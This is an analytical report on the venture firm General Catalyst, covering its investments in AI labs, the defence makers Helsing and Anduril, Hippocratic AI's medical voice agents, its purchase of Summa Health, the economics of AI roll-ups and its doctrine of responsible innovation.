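# General Catalyst's AI investments and its push for responsible-innovation policy

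## What is General Catalyst, and which AI model and defence companies has it funded?

General Catalyst is an American venture capital firm. Joel Cutler and David Fialkow founded it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2000, and Hemant Taneja, its chief executive since 2021, makes most of its public arguments. A venture firm raises money from large investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys shares in young private companies, and profits when some of them sell for far more or list on a stock exchange. Many fail or stay small, so a few big successes have to make up for the rest. Taneja described the firm's early plan in a July 2026 conversation with the investor and writer Packy McCormick, which The Transcript Desk published as *Hemant Taneja & Packy McCormick on Rethinking Venture*. The first institutional fund held $200 million, and the firm aimed to own a fifth of a company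 that would sell for $1 billion, which would earn back the whole fund in one deal.

The sums have grown a good deal since then. On its website, General Catalyst reports more than $43 billion in assets under management as of September 2025 and stakes in more than 900 companies. The site still showed those figures in November 2026, so they are somewhat out of date. They also predate the firm's agreement with the investment firm Trian to buy Janus Henderson, an asset manager that Taneja says manages about half a trillion dollars. General Catalyst's largest fundraising brought in about $8 billion in October 2024. According to Tech.eu's *How General Catalyst plans to allocate its largest ever $8B global fund* (2024), $4.5 billion of this went to ordinary venture investing, $1.5 billion to starting companies or buying them outright, and $2 billion to accounts that the firm runs separately for particular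 investors.

Startups raise money by issuing new shares in rounds, usually labelled Series A, Series B and so on. A lead investor sets the terms and usually invests the most, and other investors join on those terms. The post-money valuation is the company's value in that round, including the new money, so investors who put €385 million into a company at a €2 billion post-money valuation together own about 19% of it. The lead normally does the most due diligence (the checks made before investing) and has the best chance of attaching conditions, so who leads matters for any question about responsibility.

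### Mistral AI and open weights

Mistral AI is a Paris company that trains large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google's DeepMind, started it in April 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, who came from Meta. General Catalyst has invested in all four of Mistral's lettered funding rounds (Series A onward) and led one of them.

The Californian venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the first round, Mistral AI's €385 million Series A, according to *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI's €385 Million Series A Funding*, by General Catalyst's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. General Catalyst led the second round, in June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *French open-source AI model startup Mistral AI raises $640M at $6B valuation* (2024). Verdict, citing the Financial Times, reported that this round consisted of €468 million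 in shares and €132 million in debt, and that the founders still held a majority. The chip-equipment maker ASML led the third round. The terms of that round come from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI's €1.7 Billion Series* (2025), and those of the fourth from the firm's *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI's €3 Billion Series* (2026).

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Lead investor | General Catalyst's part | €1 of shares from this round, at the Series D price |
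|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, December 2023 | €385m | €2bn | a16z | Participant | €7.1 |
| Series B, June 2024 | €600m, including debt | €5.8bn | General Catalyst | Lead | €2.7 |
| Series C, September 2025 | €1.7bn | €11.7bn | ASML | Participant | €1.5 |
| Series D, September 2026 | €3bn | €21bn | Samsung Electronics | Participant | €1.0 |

Mistral's valuation rose 10.5 times between the first of these rounds and the last. General Catalyst's money did not. Part of the €21 billion is simply cash that later investors paid in, €3 billion of it in the last round alone. Each round also created new shares, which shrink the slice that earlier shareholders own. An investor with 10% of Mistral after the Series A who bought nothing more would hold about 6.7% after the Series D, and that slice would have grown from €200 million to about €1.4 billion, or 7.1 times. (The last column of the table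 works the same way. It assumes that all the money in the third and fourth rounds bought new shares and that Mistral issued no others. If staff received new shares as well, the true multiples are lower.)

General Catalyst also kept buying at higher prices. The announcements do not disclose how much it invested, but a firm that put €20 million into the Series A and €100 million into each later round would now hold shares worth about €660 million, roughly double the €320 million it invested. That gain would exist only on paper until somebody bought the shares. Taneja is scathing about investors who chase such gains, a practice he calls the markup game. He told McCormick that his firm cut the stated value of its own portfolio by 40% after the pandemic boom and made another cut early in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models raised doubts about the long-term value of software companies.

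In *Our Investment in Mistral AI* (2023), General Catalyst gave trust as its reason for backing Mistral. The firm argued that open source lets outside developers shape infrastructure that many people depend on, keeps systems compatible with one another, and earns confidence through transparency. It also credited Mistral's developer community with ensuring "the robust design of guardrails for the broader ecosystem", but did not name any guardrails or cite any tests.

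The argument draws on a comparison with ordinary open-source software, and the firm mentioned GitLab and several other open-source companies it had funded. Anyone can read open-source code, find a fault and fix it. An open-weight model lets anyone its licence permits download and run its trained parameters, but those parameters are billions of numbers, and a programmer can learn very little about how the model will behave by reading them. Outsiders can still learn something useful by running, probing and retraining the model, but it is less transparent than the comparison suggests.

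The safety objection to releasing a model's weights is that the company loses control of the copies people download. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies of weights it has already released, and people who hold a copy can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Defenders of open release reply that a hospital or a ministry can run such a model on its own machines, without sending data abroad or depending on a foreign supplier that might cut it off. They add that one more release changes little when equally capable weights are already on the internet. This last argument is strong for a middling model but weak for the first one to cross some dangerous threshold, so the dispute depends on what each model can do. For an investor, the objection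 mostly affects timing, because any checks it wants have to happen before release, while the weights can still be withheld.

By 2026 Taneja was defending open models on other grounds. He told McCormick that today's models can already handle perhaps 90 to 95% of the knowledge work most people do, that businesses will therefore mix cheap open models with expensive ones, and that countries will want models under their own control. This seems to be an argument about price and sovereignty rather than guardrails, and it doesn't depend on open models being safer.

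### The Anthropic stake

McCormick reminded Taneja that he had earlier declined to back laboratories pursuing artificial general intelligence, because he thought models would become a commodity, but had then made Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, his largest investment. Taneja answered that he had underestimated how fast business would concentrate in the leading laboratories once every chief executive adopted the technology at the same time. General Catalyst invested at Anthropic's $60 billion valuation, betting that Claude would become both a product and a platform for other people's products.

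Anthropic's valuation has since risen far above that. General Catalyst was among the investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation (Anthropic, 2026), which almost made it the first private company worth $1 trillion, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*. General Catalyst was listed among 18 "significant investors" in that round, behind ten firms that led or co-led it. A place that far down the list probably gives General Catalyst little influence over how Anthropic behaves, however profitable the investment is.

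Taneja has doubts about Anthropic's business. He said that if open models keep driving down the price of intelligence, Anthropic may need about a trillion dollars of revenue to pay for its infrastructure, and that the obvious way to get it is to enter the markets of the companies that build on Claude. He also worries about the race between AI laboratories, including at least two in which General Catalyst owns shares. According to the firm's summary, his third quarterly review describes AI's greatest risk as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is safest for itself and all of them end up worse off.

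### Global resilience

General Catalyst uses the term "global resilience" for its investments in defence, energy, industry and other systems a country depends on. The firm argues that rivalry between great powers has made long supply chains and ageing institutions dangerous, and that each region now needs its own capacity in the industries that matter most. It counted both Mistral and its weapons companies among these investments.

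General Catalyst's argument for investing in defence predates the label. In the firm's *Investing in Defense* (2019), Taneja traced the defence industry's problems to the mergers of the 1990s, which left five big contractors with about 30% of the Pentagon's contracting budget by 2018. Commercial research boomed in those years while the contractors' own research stagnated. He blamed Pentagon procurement. Its long lists of requirements told suppliers how to solve a problem, an approach that works for battleships but not for software. It also often paid suppliers their costs plus a fixed mark-up, known as cost-plus, which rewards delay. Venture investors had sensible reasons to stay out, since margins were thin and the big contractors seldom bought fast-growing startups. Taneja thought that procurement was at last changing. He also described an investor who had served in Afghanistan and said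 Amazon was the technology company that had helped him most there, because his unit ordered long antennae from it to probe for bombs.

Seven years later, in October 2026, Taneja and Bob Sternfels applied the argument to the whole economy in a Fortune article, *Anthropic and General Catalyst* (2026). It argues that stock prices reflect the cost of resilience immediately but its value only after a shock. They find this gap in customer demand, supply chains, company debt and the shared systems that companies rely on. In their analysis, health care, defence and energy do well because regulation and institutional trust protect them from digital rivals, and demand for them can rise when conditions get worse.

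This argument has some force as an investment case, but the evidence is thin. The paper claims that resilience is visible in advance, but its examples are companies whose precautions have already proved useful: Amazon's spare warehouses in 2001, Aramco's pipelines during the Iran war, and TSMC's factories in Arizona. A fair test would also count the companies that paid for spare capacity and never needed it. The paper's fourth point is that a company can look resilient while using up the resilience of the system around it, as when AI data centres draw on the electricity grid's spare capacity. This is relevant to General Catalyst's own investment in Anthropic, which announced agreements for up to ten gigawatts of new computing capacity along with its May funding.

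### Helsing and Anduril

Helsing is a Munich company that Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded in 2021 to build AI for European armed forces. General Catalyst led its €209 million Series B in September 2023, which the Swedish arms maker Saab joined, and its €450 million Series C in July 2024. Helsing (2024) said the Series C would fund research and the defence of NATO's eastern flank. The round reportedly valued the company at €5 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Defense technology startup Helsing raises €450M at reported €5B valuation*). General Catalyst also joined the Series E, which raised $1.8 billion at an $18 billion valuation. According to White & Case, Lightspeed Venture Partners co-led that round and General Catalyst was one of many participants.

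When General Catalyst first invested in Helsing, it praised the company's "software-only approach". Helsing was supplying AI for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet and for the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter programme, and it had staff in Ukraine supporting frontline operations. It has since moved into hardware, so an investor who checked the company in 2023 would have assessed a rather different business. Helsing's main products now include the HX-2, a drone that destroys itself on its target, and Altra, software for finding and striking targets, according to Contrary Research. In June 2025 Helsing bought an aircraft maker, and Helsing's AI agent completed a test flight in a Saab Gripen E fighter.

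In its funding announcement, Helsing (2023) promised an intentional approach to "transparency, explainability and the effectiveness of the human in the loop". General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Helsing* repeats this assurance word for word, along with the press release's next sentence, about recruiting from a wide range of backgrounds. The firm may well have done careful checks of its own, but it published the company's description of itself. "Human in the loop" can mean a soldier who picks the target, one who approves a target that software has picked, or one who watches and may call off the attack. These roles leave very different amounts of judgement to the person.

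General Catalyst's *Re-emphasizing Our Conviction in Helsing*, which accompanied the 2024 round, argues that defence must come first because Europe cannot produce leading AI companies if its democracy is in danger. It does not help resolve the question of control.

Anduril, founded in California in 2017, is the American counterpart and a much bigger investment. General Catalyst invested in its seed round that year, when few venture firms would invest in weapons, and says it co-led the Series B in 2019. a16z (2019), which joined in that round, named General Catalyst as an existing investor. General Catalyst took part again when Anduril raised $1.48 billion. Other firms have led the recent rounds. Founders Fund led those at valuations of $14 billion and $30.5 billion. Thrive Capital and a16z led the May 2026 round, in which Anduril raised $5 billion at a $61 billion valuation, as SiliconANGLE's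 *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026) reported.

*Anduril Industries* gives the fullest account of how Anduril's weapons work, but its author, Harrison, is a partner at Contrary, which owns Anduril shares. The centre of the business is Lattice, a software system that merges data from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture, identifies and tracks objects, and passes the operator's orders to drones or interceptors. Harrison says people designate targets and match weapons to them, and the AI does everything else up to pulling the trigger. A later addition lets groups of unmanned vehicles carry out a mission under human supervision without an operator steering each one.

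Formally, then, a person still decides. But Harrison also reports that Lattice has cut the time some teams need to shoot down a cruise missile from 10–15 minutes to 10 seconds. That is plainly a gain against an incoming missile. If operators had to decide that quickly about people or vehicles on the ground, they would meet the formal rule that a person decides but have little time to do more than accept what the software proposes.

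### The argument over funding weapons

General Catalyst set out its position on human control at a Senate forum on AI and national security in December 2023. Carlson (2023), in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, said that the firm wanted defence systems deployed only when ready and "with sufficient human interaction in the loop", but she did not define "sufficient". Her reason was an odd one: hasty deployment might cause mistakes that slow the adoption of AI across society, which she called the firm's ultimate goal. She drew a parallel with health care, where lives are at stake, but did not otherwise address the people whom a mistaken strike might kill.

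Anthropic, another of the firm's portfolio companies, has taken a stricter position. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Under Secretary of War Emil Michael publicly criticised it for keeping such restrictions. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. General Catalyst can hold shares in both Anthropic and Anduril without contradiction, because a developer may think its own model unfit for a task that a purpose-built system can do. Still, the firm profits from companies on both sides of the disagreement, and its call for "sufficient" human involvement is vague enough to be consistent with either position.

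There is a serious case for funding such companies. After Russia invaded, Ukraine needed drones that work under electronic jamming, and Helsing agreed to equip them with AI. If investors in democracies refuse to fund this work, their countries' armies will still buy equipment, but from older contractors that deliver more slowly and charge more, while rival states continue the work. Carlson described this as a contest between two AI ecosystems, centred on the United States and China.

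Critics of autonomous weapons answer that software which proposes targets makes it harder to say who is to blame for a wrongful killing, and that cheap, mass-produced weapons make it easier to start or prolong a fight. Every side can also justify arming itself as deterrence, which drives arms races, so Taneja's worry about the prisoner's dilemma applies to drones as well as chatbots. An investor whose thesis is that demand for defence can rise as conditions deteriorate also has a conflict of interest when judging how dangerous the world has become. That judgement may still be right, and the war in Ukraine is evidence of real danger, but the conflict of interest is a reason to seek someone else's opinion.

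Helsing sells only to democracies, according to Contrary Research, and General Catalyst invokes democracy throughout its own case for defence. Carlson included the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, among the allies with which the United States should align its AI rules to strengthen what she called the democratic world's AI ecosystem. Her list concerned regulation rather than arms sales, but General Catalyst has not yet said where it would refuse to sell.

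## How does General Catalyst use AI in the hospitals and service businesses it builds or buys?

General Catalyst has much more power over a business it starts or buys outright than over a company like Anthropic, where it is one of many investors. It can appoint the managers, choose the software and decide how many people to employ, so it is more responsible for how AI affects staff, patients and customers.

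General Catalyst calls this work its Creation strategy. Marc Bhargava, a managing director who co-leads it, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that it covers "incubations as well as transformations and AI enabled roll ups" (Bhargava (2025), in *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*). An incubation is a company the firm starts itself, and a transformation rebuilds an existing organisation around AI. An AI-enabled roll-up buys many small service businesses and automates part of their work. The firm set aside $1.5 billion for this strategy in 2024.

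The effects of ownership are clearest in health care because General Catalyst holds shares in companies that sell medical AI and, since October 2025, has also owned hospitals that use it.

### Hippocratic AI

Hippocratic AI, one of General Catalyst's portfolio companies, makes voice agents that phone patients. The agents check how people are recovering after a hospital stay, review their medicines, explain how to prepare for a procedure and book appointments. The company designed them for low-risk work that doesn't include diagnosis. In July 2026, WellSpan Health extended the agents across inpatient and outpatient care (Pennic, 2026, *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership*).

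Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, uses specialist models to check the model that talks to patients, because a fluent language model can still get a dose wrong. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) explains the design. If a patient with advanced kidney disease mentions that she takes Advil for headaches, software transcribes her words, and several models process the transcript at the same time. The main model is trained to converse like a nurse. A medication specialist identifies the drug and checks it against her record and a list of over-the-counter drugs that are unsafe for her condition. It returns its finding in a fixed format, which ordinary program code turns into an instruction and adds to the main model's prompt. The main model then tells her to avoid Advil. Another specialist handles test results, so a patient who reports a systolic blood pressure of 500 is asked whether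 she misread it. Another brings in a human when the call needs one.

The design has to compromise between safety and speed, since a long silence on the phone is unnerving. Some specialists delay the reply until they finish. Others run in the background, and their findings reach the main model only at a later turn, when it may already have said something wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues also acknowledged that specialists can raise false alarms or give conflicting instructions.

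In the company's first large test, more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians posed as patients and rated the calls. Overall, Polaris scored about as well as human nurses. But a nurse who is acting knows the names of her drugs and probably isn't frightened, deaf or standing next to a television. The company's later work tries to deal with this. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, drew on more than 10 million real patient calls and described a system with over thirty supervisor models. They reported these error rates:

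| Task | GPT-4o | Hippocratic AI's main model alone | Full Polaris system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Handing the call to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Recognising medical speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Getting through automated phone menus | 49.7% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

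The last two columns are the most informative because they compare the same main model with and without its checkers. With the checkers, medication errors fall from about one in 32 to one in 10,000, which is good evidence for the design if the audits were sound. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because it is a general-purpose model from 2024, and much stronger models were available by the time the paper was published. Mukherjee and colleagues chose it because many voice products use it.

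The row for medical speech is more worrying. The checkers don't improve it, and they work from the same transcript as the main model, so one misheard drug name can cause errors in all of them. The company says that many apparent reasoning errors start this way, and it trains the system to ask when it is unsure. Those questions may catch nearly every mishearing that matters, but a medication error rate of 0.01% would also be easier to reach if the auditors judged the system against its transcript rather than the patient's actual words.

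The company also reports a clinical safety score of 99.9%. If this counts calls, 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 calls, and the score doesn't measure how serious those failures were. The company's own staff wrote both papers. We also can't tell from error rates whether patients end up healthier than they would after a call from a nurse, or after no call at all. If a hospital has no nurses to spare, the realistic alternative may be no call, and a fairly good automated call could easily be better than that.

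Independent evidence is much weaker. In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) think that such agents could extend the reach of doctors and nurses, but only with "rigorous validation". They give an informed opinion about the technology in general and did not test Polaris. WellSpan's expansion suggests that it is a satisfied customer, but doesn't show that Polaris is safe.

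Nurses object to the purpose of AI "nurses" as well as their quality. In 2024, Hippocratic AI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced AI "nurses" that would cost $9 an hour, while a registered nurse earns roughly $40. National Nurses United, a US union, attacked the announcement and said that the goal was profit. Tech Policy Press reported that nurses also reject the idea that AI is the answer to staff shortages. Hippocratic AI has since dropped the $9 figure and now stresses its services and careful testing. It declined to be interviewed for the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

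Bhargava described the company to Congress as making "software for nurses" and cited it to argue for supervised trials of medical AI. He said that nurses spend 42% or more of their time on tasks other than treating patients, according to the record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). His description is a little generous, because Polaris makes phone calls itself rather than helping nurses make them. Whether this relieves nurses or replaces them depends on what the hospital does with the hours it saves.

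### Summa Health

General Catalyst now makes that decision itself at Summa Health, a hospital group in Akron, Ohio, with about 8,000 employees and its own insurer, SummaCare. Summa was a nonprofit with poor operating returns and heavy debt, Healthcare Dive reported. General Catalyst created a subsidiary, the Health Assurance Transformation Company (HATCo), to buy it. HATCo's first head was Marc Harrison, who had run the large hospital group Intermountain. HATCo planned to move Summa towards value-based care, which rewards a hospital for keeping patients well rather than for each treatment, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways on General Catalyst's Plan to Acquire Summa Health* (2024). The two sides agreed on a price of $485 million in October 2024.

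A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders to receive the money when it is sold. Its assets serve a charitable purpose, and Ohio law requires the attorney general to check that the buyer pays full value and that the proceeds still serve that purpose. The proceeds from Summa's sale first helped pay off its debts, and the rest went to a new community foundation. Because the debts were fixed, any increase in the price would go entirely to the foundation.

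Ohio Attorney General Dave Yost approved the sale in June 2025 on ten conditions, listed in his office's *Conditional Approval of Proposed Transaction by Nonprofit Health Care Entity* (2025). HATCo had to pay $15 million more in cash and give the foundation $15 million of non-voting HATCo shares, which brought the total to $515 million. The foundation may not fund the hospitals, which stops the sale money from flowing back to the buyer. For ten years, HATCo must report annually to the attorney general on whether it has kept its promises, which he can enforce.

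The promises are fairly strong. HATCo must invest at least $350 million within five years and another $200 million within seven. It needs the foundation's written consent to sell or close a hospital in the first ten years. Three local people sit on the hospital board, and HATCo cannot reduce charity care or end emergency, trauma, obstetric or mental health services unless a majority of those three agree. Staff got less protection, since HATCo guaranteed their jobs and benefits for only one year. None of the ten conditions covers how Summa chooses, tests or supervises AI. The attorney general was protecting a charity's assets under a law that doesn't address software.

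A residents' group, Summa Is Not For Sale, had asked Yost to investigate the deal. It argued that the sale might enrich private parties with charitable assets and break the trust under which Summa had built up those assets, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio AG asked to probe Summa Health's proposed sale to General Catalyst*. After the conditions came out, the group still thought the price was too low, but its member Jeff Barge said the conditions had improved the deal's transparency and its benefits to the community, Asser reported.

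The sale closed in October 2025. It eliminated Summa's $850 million of debt and ended its tax exemption, and some employees lost access to federal loan repayment programmes for nonprofit workers, Signal Akron reported. Barge told the paper he feared Summa would raise profits by denying care, a particular danger when a hospital owns its own insurer. Daryl Tol, HATCo's chief executive, had counted the insurer among his reasons for choosing Summa. Both views reflect the same incentive, because an owner that collects premiums saves money when a member stays out of hospital, whether early care made the stay unnecessary or the insurer refused to authorise it. Studies have found that quality falls and prices rise after deals of this kind, according to Healthcare Dive, which supports Barge's caution.

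Tol's reply is that HATCo can wait for returns. He said in May 2026 that neither HATCo nor Summa has shareholders pressing for immediate returns, Becker's Hospital Review reported. That may be true, but the attorney general's letter mentions HATCo's "other passive investors", and General Catalyst's own investors will still want their money back with a profit at some point.

Summa introduced AI gradually. By the time the sale closed, primary care doctors were using ambient listening, software that follows a consultation and drafts the notes. Summa hopes it will save each doctor 45 minutes a day. Chief Operating Officer Ben Sutton said that this would free up capacity for patients, and that people who prefer to talk to a human will still be able to. By June 2026, patients were getting AI phone calls before surgery and after going home, according to STAT's *Executives reveal tech initiatives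 at Summa Health*.

In August Summa named its first eight technology suppliers, including Aidoc for medical imaging, Commure for notes and billing, and Hippocratic AI for calls to patients. General Catalyst has invested in all eight, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Summa Health to partner with 8 HATCo tech companies on transformation*. Percepta, another General Catalyst company, is working with HATCo on a "command center" to link them. Summa was therefore still at an early stage in late 2026. It had chosen its suppliers, and a new chief executive, Jennifer Eslinger, was due to start in September. The job guarantee reached its one-year minimum in October, as the larger AI programme was starting.

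Summa's choice of suppliers creates a conflict of interest. Signal Akron reported that General Catalyst plans to use Summa as a "test kitchen" for the more than 100 health companies it has invested in. HATCo wants to pass on what works to more than two dozen partner hospital groups, so success in Akron would make General Catalyst's shares in the suppliers more valuable. Axios (2026) reported that these suppliers hope to take on established billing firms and well-funded makers of note-taking software. Because Summa's owner gains when a supplier's product stays, managers could upset it by dropping a disappointing one, a risk that an ordinary hospital doesn't face.

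The arrangement also has advantages. Hospitals adopt new technology slowly, which is why the firm bought one, and developers who can watch nurses use their software will find faults sooner. General Catalyst also loses money if Summa does badly. But that loss may be small compared with what it could earn from a supplier that sells to hundreds of hospitals, so the firm's stake in Summa is a weak safeguard.

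### AI-enabled roll-ups

Roll-ups apply the same approach to ordinary service businesses. The investor first pays a team to build AI tools for one kind of office work, such as accounting. It then buys a profitable firm that does this work by hand. The firm's clients come with it, so nobody has to persuade them to buy unfamiliar software. The new owner automates what it can, and the higher profit helps pay for the next acquisition.

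An invented example shows how much depends on the third step. A roll-up pays $8 million for an accounting firm with $10 million in revenue and $1 million in profit. AI tools cost $300,000 a year.

| $ million a year | Before | AI saves 30% of labour | AI saves 10% of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Labour | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Other costs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI tools | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
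| Profit | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Years of profit needed to cover the $8m price | 8.0 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Wages are by far the largest cost and profit is thin, so a moderate saving on wages nearly triples the profit. With a small saving, the purchase is a rather ordinary investment. Even in the good case, the extra $1.8 million a year would take more than four years to pay for a second firm at the same price. In the weak case, the smaller extra profit would take twenty years. A roll-up that wants to grow quickly therefore needs loans or a rich backer, however well its AI tools work.

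Bhargava told Congress that AI can now automate 80% of bookkeeping, 50% of some call-centre work and 20% of advanced accounting, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If the staff of the invented firm spend a quarter of their time on bookkeeping and the rest on advanced accounting, AI could automate 35% of their hours by his figures, which is better than the good case in the table. A firm that does only advanced accounting would reach 20%.

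He cited no study for these numbers in his answer, and he has an interest in making them high. They also describe tasks, while a roll-up's profit depends on wages. Freeing an hour a day for each of eight accountants doesn't remove one accountant from the payroll unless the firm can reorganise the work among the other seven.

Errors reduce the saving further. The Hippocratic AI results suggest the size of the problem, although they come from health care and from the company itself. Its main model working alone got 15% of forms wrong, and somebody would have had to read all of them to find the bad ones. Adding the checkers cut this to 0.5%, but they did not help with automated phone menus, where the system still failed 18% of the time. So a firm can't always stop paying people to do a task that AI can do. If checking and correcting used up half the hours saved in the good case, the invented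 firm's profit would be $1.75 million, not $2.8 million.

Competition could take much of the rest. Rival accountants can buy similar tools, and clients who know this will ask for lower fees. A 10% price cut would cost the invented firm $1 million a year. It would still earn $1.8 million in the good case, but only $0.4 million in the weak case, which is less than it earned before automating.

Bhargava told the subcommittee that automation frees people for harder tasks. This is possible, but the profits in the table depend on the firm spending $2.1 million less on wages, which at $70,000 per employee means cutting 30 of its 100 jobs. If the firm instead moved those employees to harder work, its wage bill would stay at $7 million and its profit would fall to $0.7 million until that work brought in new income. To reach a profit of $2.8 million without cutting jobs, it would have to raise revenue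 by 21%, to $12.1 million, with no rise in other costs.

Some businesses could manage that. A hospital short of nurses has work for any nurse with a free hour, and an accounting firm that turns clients away could start to accept them. It would be harder for a call centre, because the companies that hire it mostly want to pay for fewer calls. Call centre staff also leave often, so an owner can shrink the workforce by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. Moving the bookkeepers to harder work would be difficult because advanced accounting takes years to learn, and junior staff have usually learned it by starting with the routine work that AI would now do.

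## What does the firm mean by responsible innovation, and what did its 2023 AI commitments ask for?

The loss of those bookkeeping jobs is the sort of effect Taneja says a company should plan for before it launches anything, an approach he calls responsible innovation. In *The Era of “Move Fast and Break Things” Is Over*, a Harvard Business Review essay whose title quotes Facebook's old motto, Taneja (2019) complained that founders had rushed products to consumers without asking why the offline rules they bypassed existed. The Facebook scandal had made the public less forgiving, so he thought investors should change what they look for.

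Startups usually begin with a minimum viable product, the simplest version that will show whether anyone wants it. Taneja told investors to look for a "minimum virtuous product" instead, and gave them eight questions for judging whether founders had thought about unintended harm. In a passage that PHIndia reposted, he listed genomics, blockchain, drones, virtual reality and 3D printing, but not AI, as the technologies he expected to change lives most.

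He expanded the argument in *Intended Consequences* (2022), which he wrote with Kevin Maney. In O'Reilly's extract from the book, *Principles and Practices of Responsible Innovation*, they predict that the most successful companies of the next couple of decades will be those that practise responsible innovation. They also criticise the drive for enormous scale, the winner-take-all mentality and the habit of putting shareholders above everyone else, according to 3D InCites' *Two Pillars* (2022).

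Taneja assumes that most harm is accidental. In a talk at Stanford, *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms* (Stanford eCorner, 2021), he said that founders need to think about second- and third-order effects, meaning the consequences of a product's consequences. If a delivery app gets dinner to people faster, for example, a second-order effect might be that more couriers jump red lights. He said founders should then monitor what their technology does and look for ways to align their short-term business goals with their long-term ones.

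General Catalyst (2022) described responsible innovation as intentional, inclusive and impactful. In its view, a company should anticipate its side effects, consider everyone it affects and have both a business case and a social one. The firm's main example was its own approach to health care, which was still a plan because it had not yet bought Summa Health.

### Does responsibility pay?

Taneja's case to other investors is mostly financial. In General Catalyst's *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation* (2021), he argued that the best investments grow for many years, and that society only lets companies do this if they serve its long-term interests. He concluded that investors face "a false choice between impact and financial return". He presented this argument as a rejection of the economist Milton Friedman's view that a company exists to make money for its shareholders.

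But if responsibility always pays in the long run, a patient follower of Friedman would behave responsibly too. Taneja's doctrine differs from Friedman's only when a company can make more money by doing harm, and Taneja says little about that case.

The evidence is also thin. Taneja mentioned Stripe, Gusto, Canva and other portfolio companies that were thriving in late 2021, but nearly every technology company was thriving then, and his firm later marked its portfolio down sharply. A proper test would compare careful and careless startups, including those that failed, after ten years. General Catalyst's posts on the doctrine don't attempt this. There are also obvious counterexamples. Tobacco companies rewarded their shareholders for decades after doctors had linked smoking to cancer, and Facebook passed $1 trillion in market value in 2021, two years after Taneja's essay. Taneja could answer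 that Facebook may still face a backlash from society, but his prediction is hard to disprove because it has no deadline.

Whether responsible innovation is profitable for an investor depends largely on when the investor sells. Suppose a startup's investors can sell their shares for $100 million in seven years if it launches now, or for $80 million if it first spends a year on tests. Launching without the tests also carries a 50% chance of a scandal in year fifteen that costs the company $300 million. A permanent owner is better off financially with the tests, because the expected loss of $150 million is much bigger than the extra $20 million. An investor who will sell in year seven is better off without them, unless buyers can see the scandal coming and offer less. If the victims can neither sue nor take their business elsewhere, the harm may never cost the company anything, and even a permanent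 owner makes more money by ignoring it.

In *A Manifesto for Responsible AI* (2023), General Catalyst imagined a deepfake (a cloned video or voice) spreading false information, and asked whether the investors who had funded the software should have withheld their money. The firm did not answer the question, but concluded that developers, users, officials and investors all share responsibility.

The manifesto also claims that the firm's values guide every discussion of an AI investment and every investment memo. Before investing, staff ask what the company wants to change, whom it might hurt, whether its team can understand those people and what might go wrong as it grows. (In 2025 the firm described four checks to Congress.) The questions are sensible, but the manifesto doesn't say which answers would stop an investment, and investment memos are normally confidential.

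Taneja's emphasis seems to have changed since 2021, when he talked about inclusion, the environment and workforce diversity. His October 2026 article with Sternfels is about resilience, which is different because a resilient company can still treat people badly. Their warning about companies that use up the resilience of the systems around them is closer to his earlier views.

### Responsible Innovation Labs

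In the 2021 essay, Taneja argued that governments could not do this job because regulators lacked the expertise and an inspector who visited an AI company would find only servers. He said investors would have to act instead, and that same week he announced a nonprofit to help them, Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL).

His co-founders were Jon Zieger, formerly the top lawyer at the payments company Stripe, and Diede van Lamoen, who had run Stripe's international business. General Catalyst was an early investor in Stripe. Zieger said in Stanford eCorner's *Toward a Future of Responsible Innovation* (2021) that he hoped investors would adopt ethical standards as criteria for choosing companies.

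Responsible Innovation Labs (2022) announced a charter in June 2022 and promised standards for responsible innovation by the end of that year. Forty organisations joined, including the investors Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital. Taneja chaired the advisory board. Of its 15 members, three worked for General Catalyst and five more led companies the firm had backed or started.

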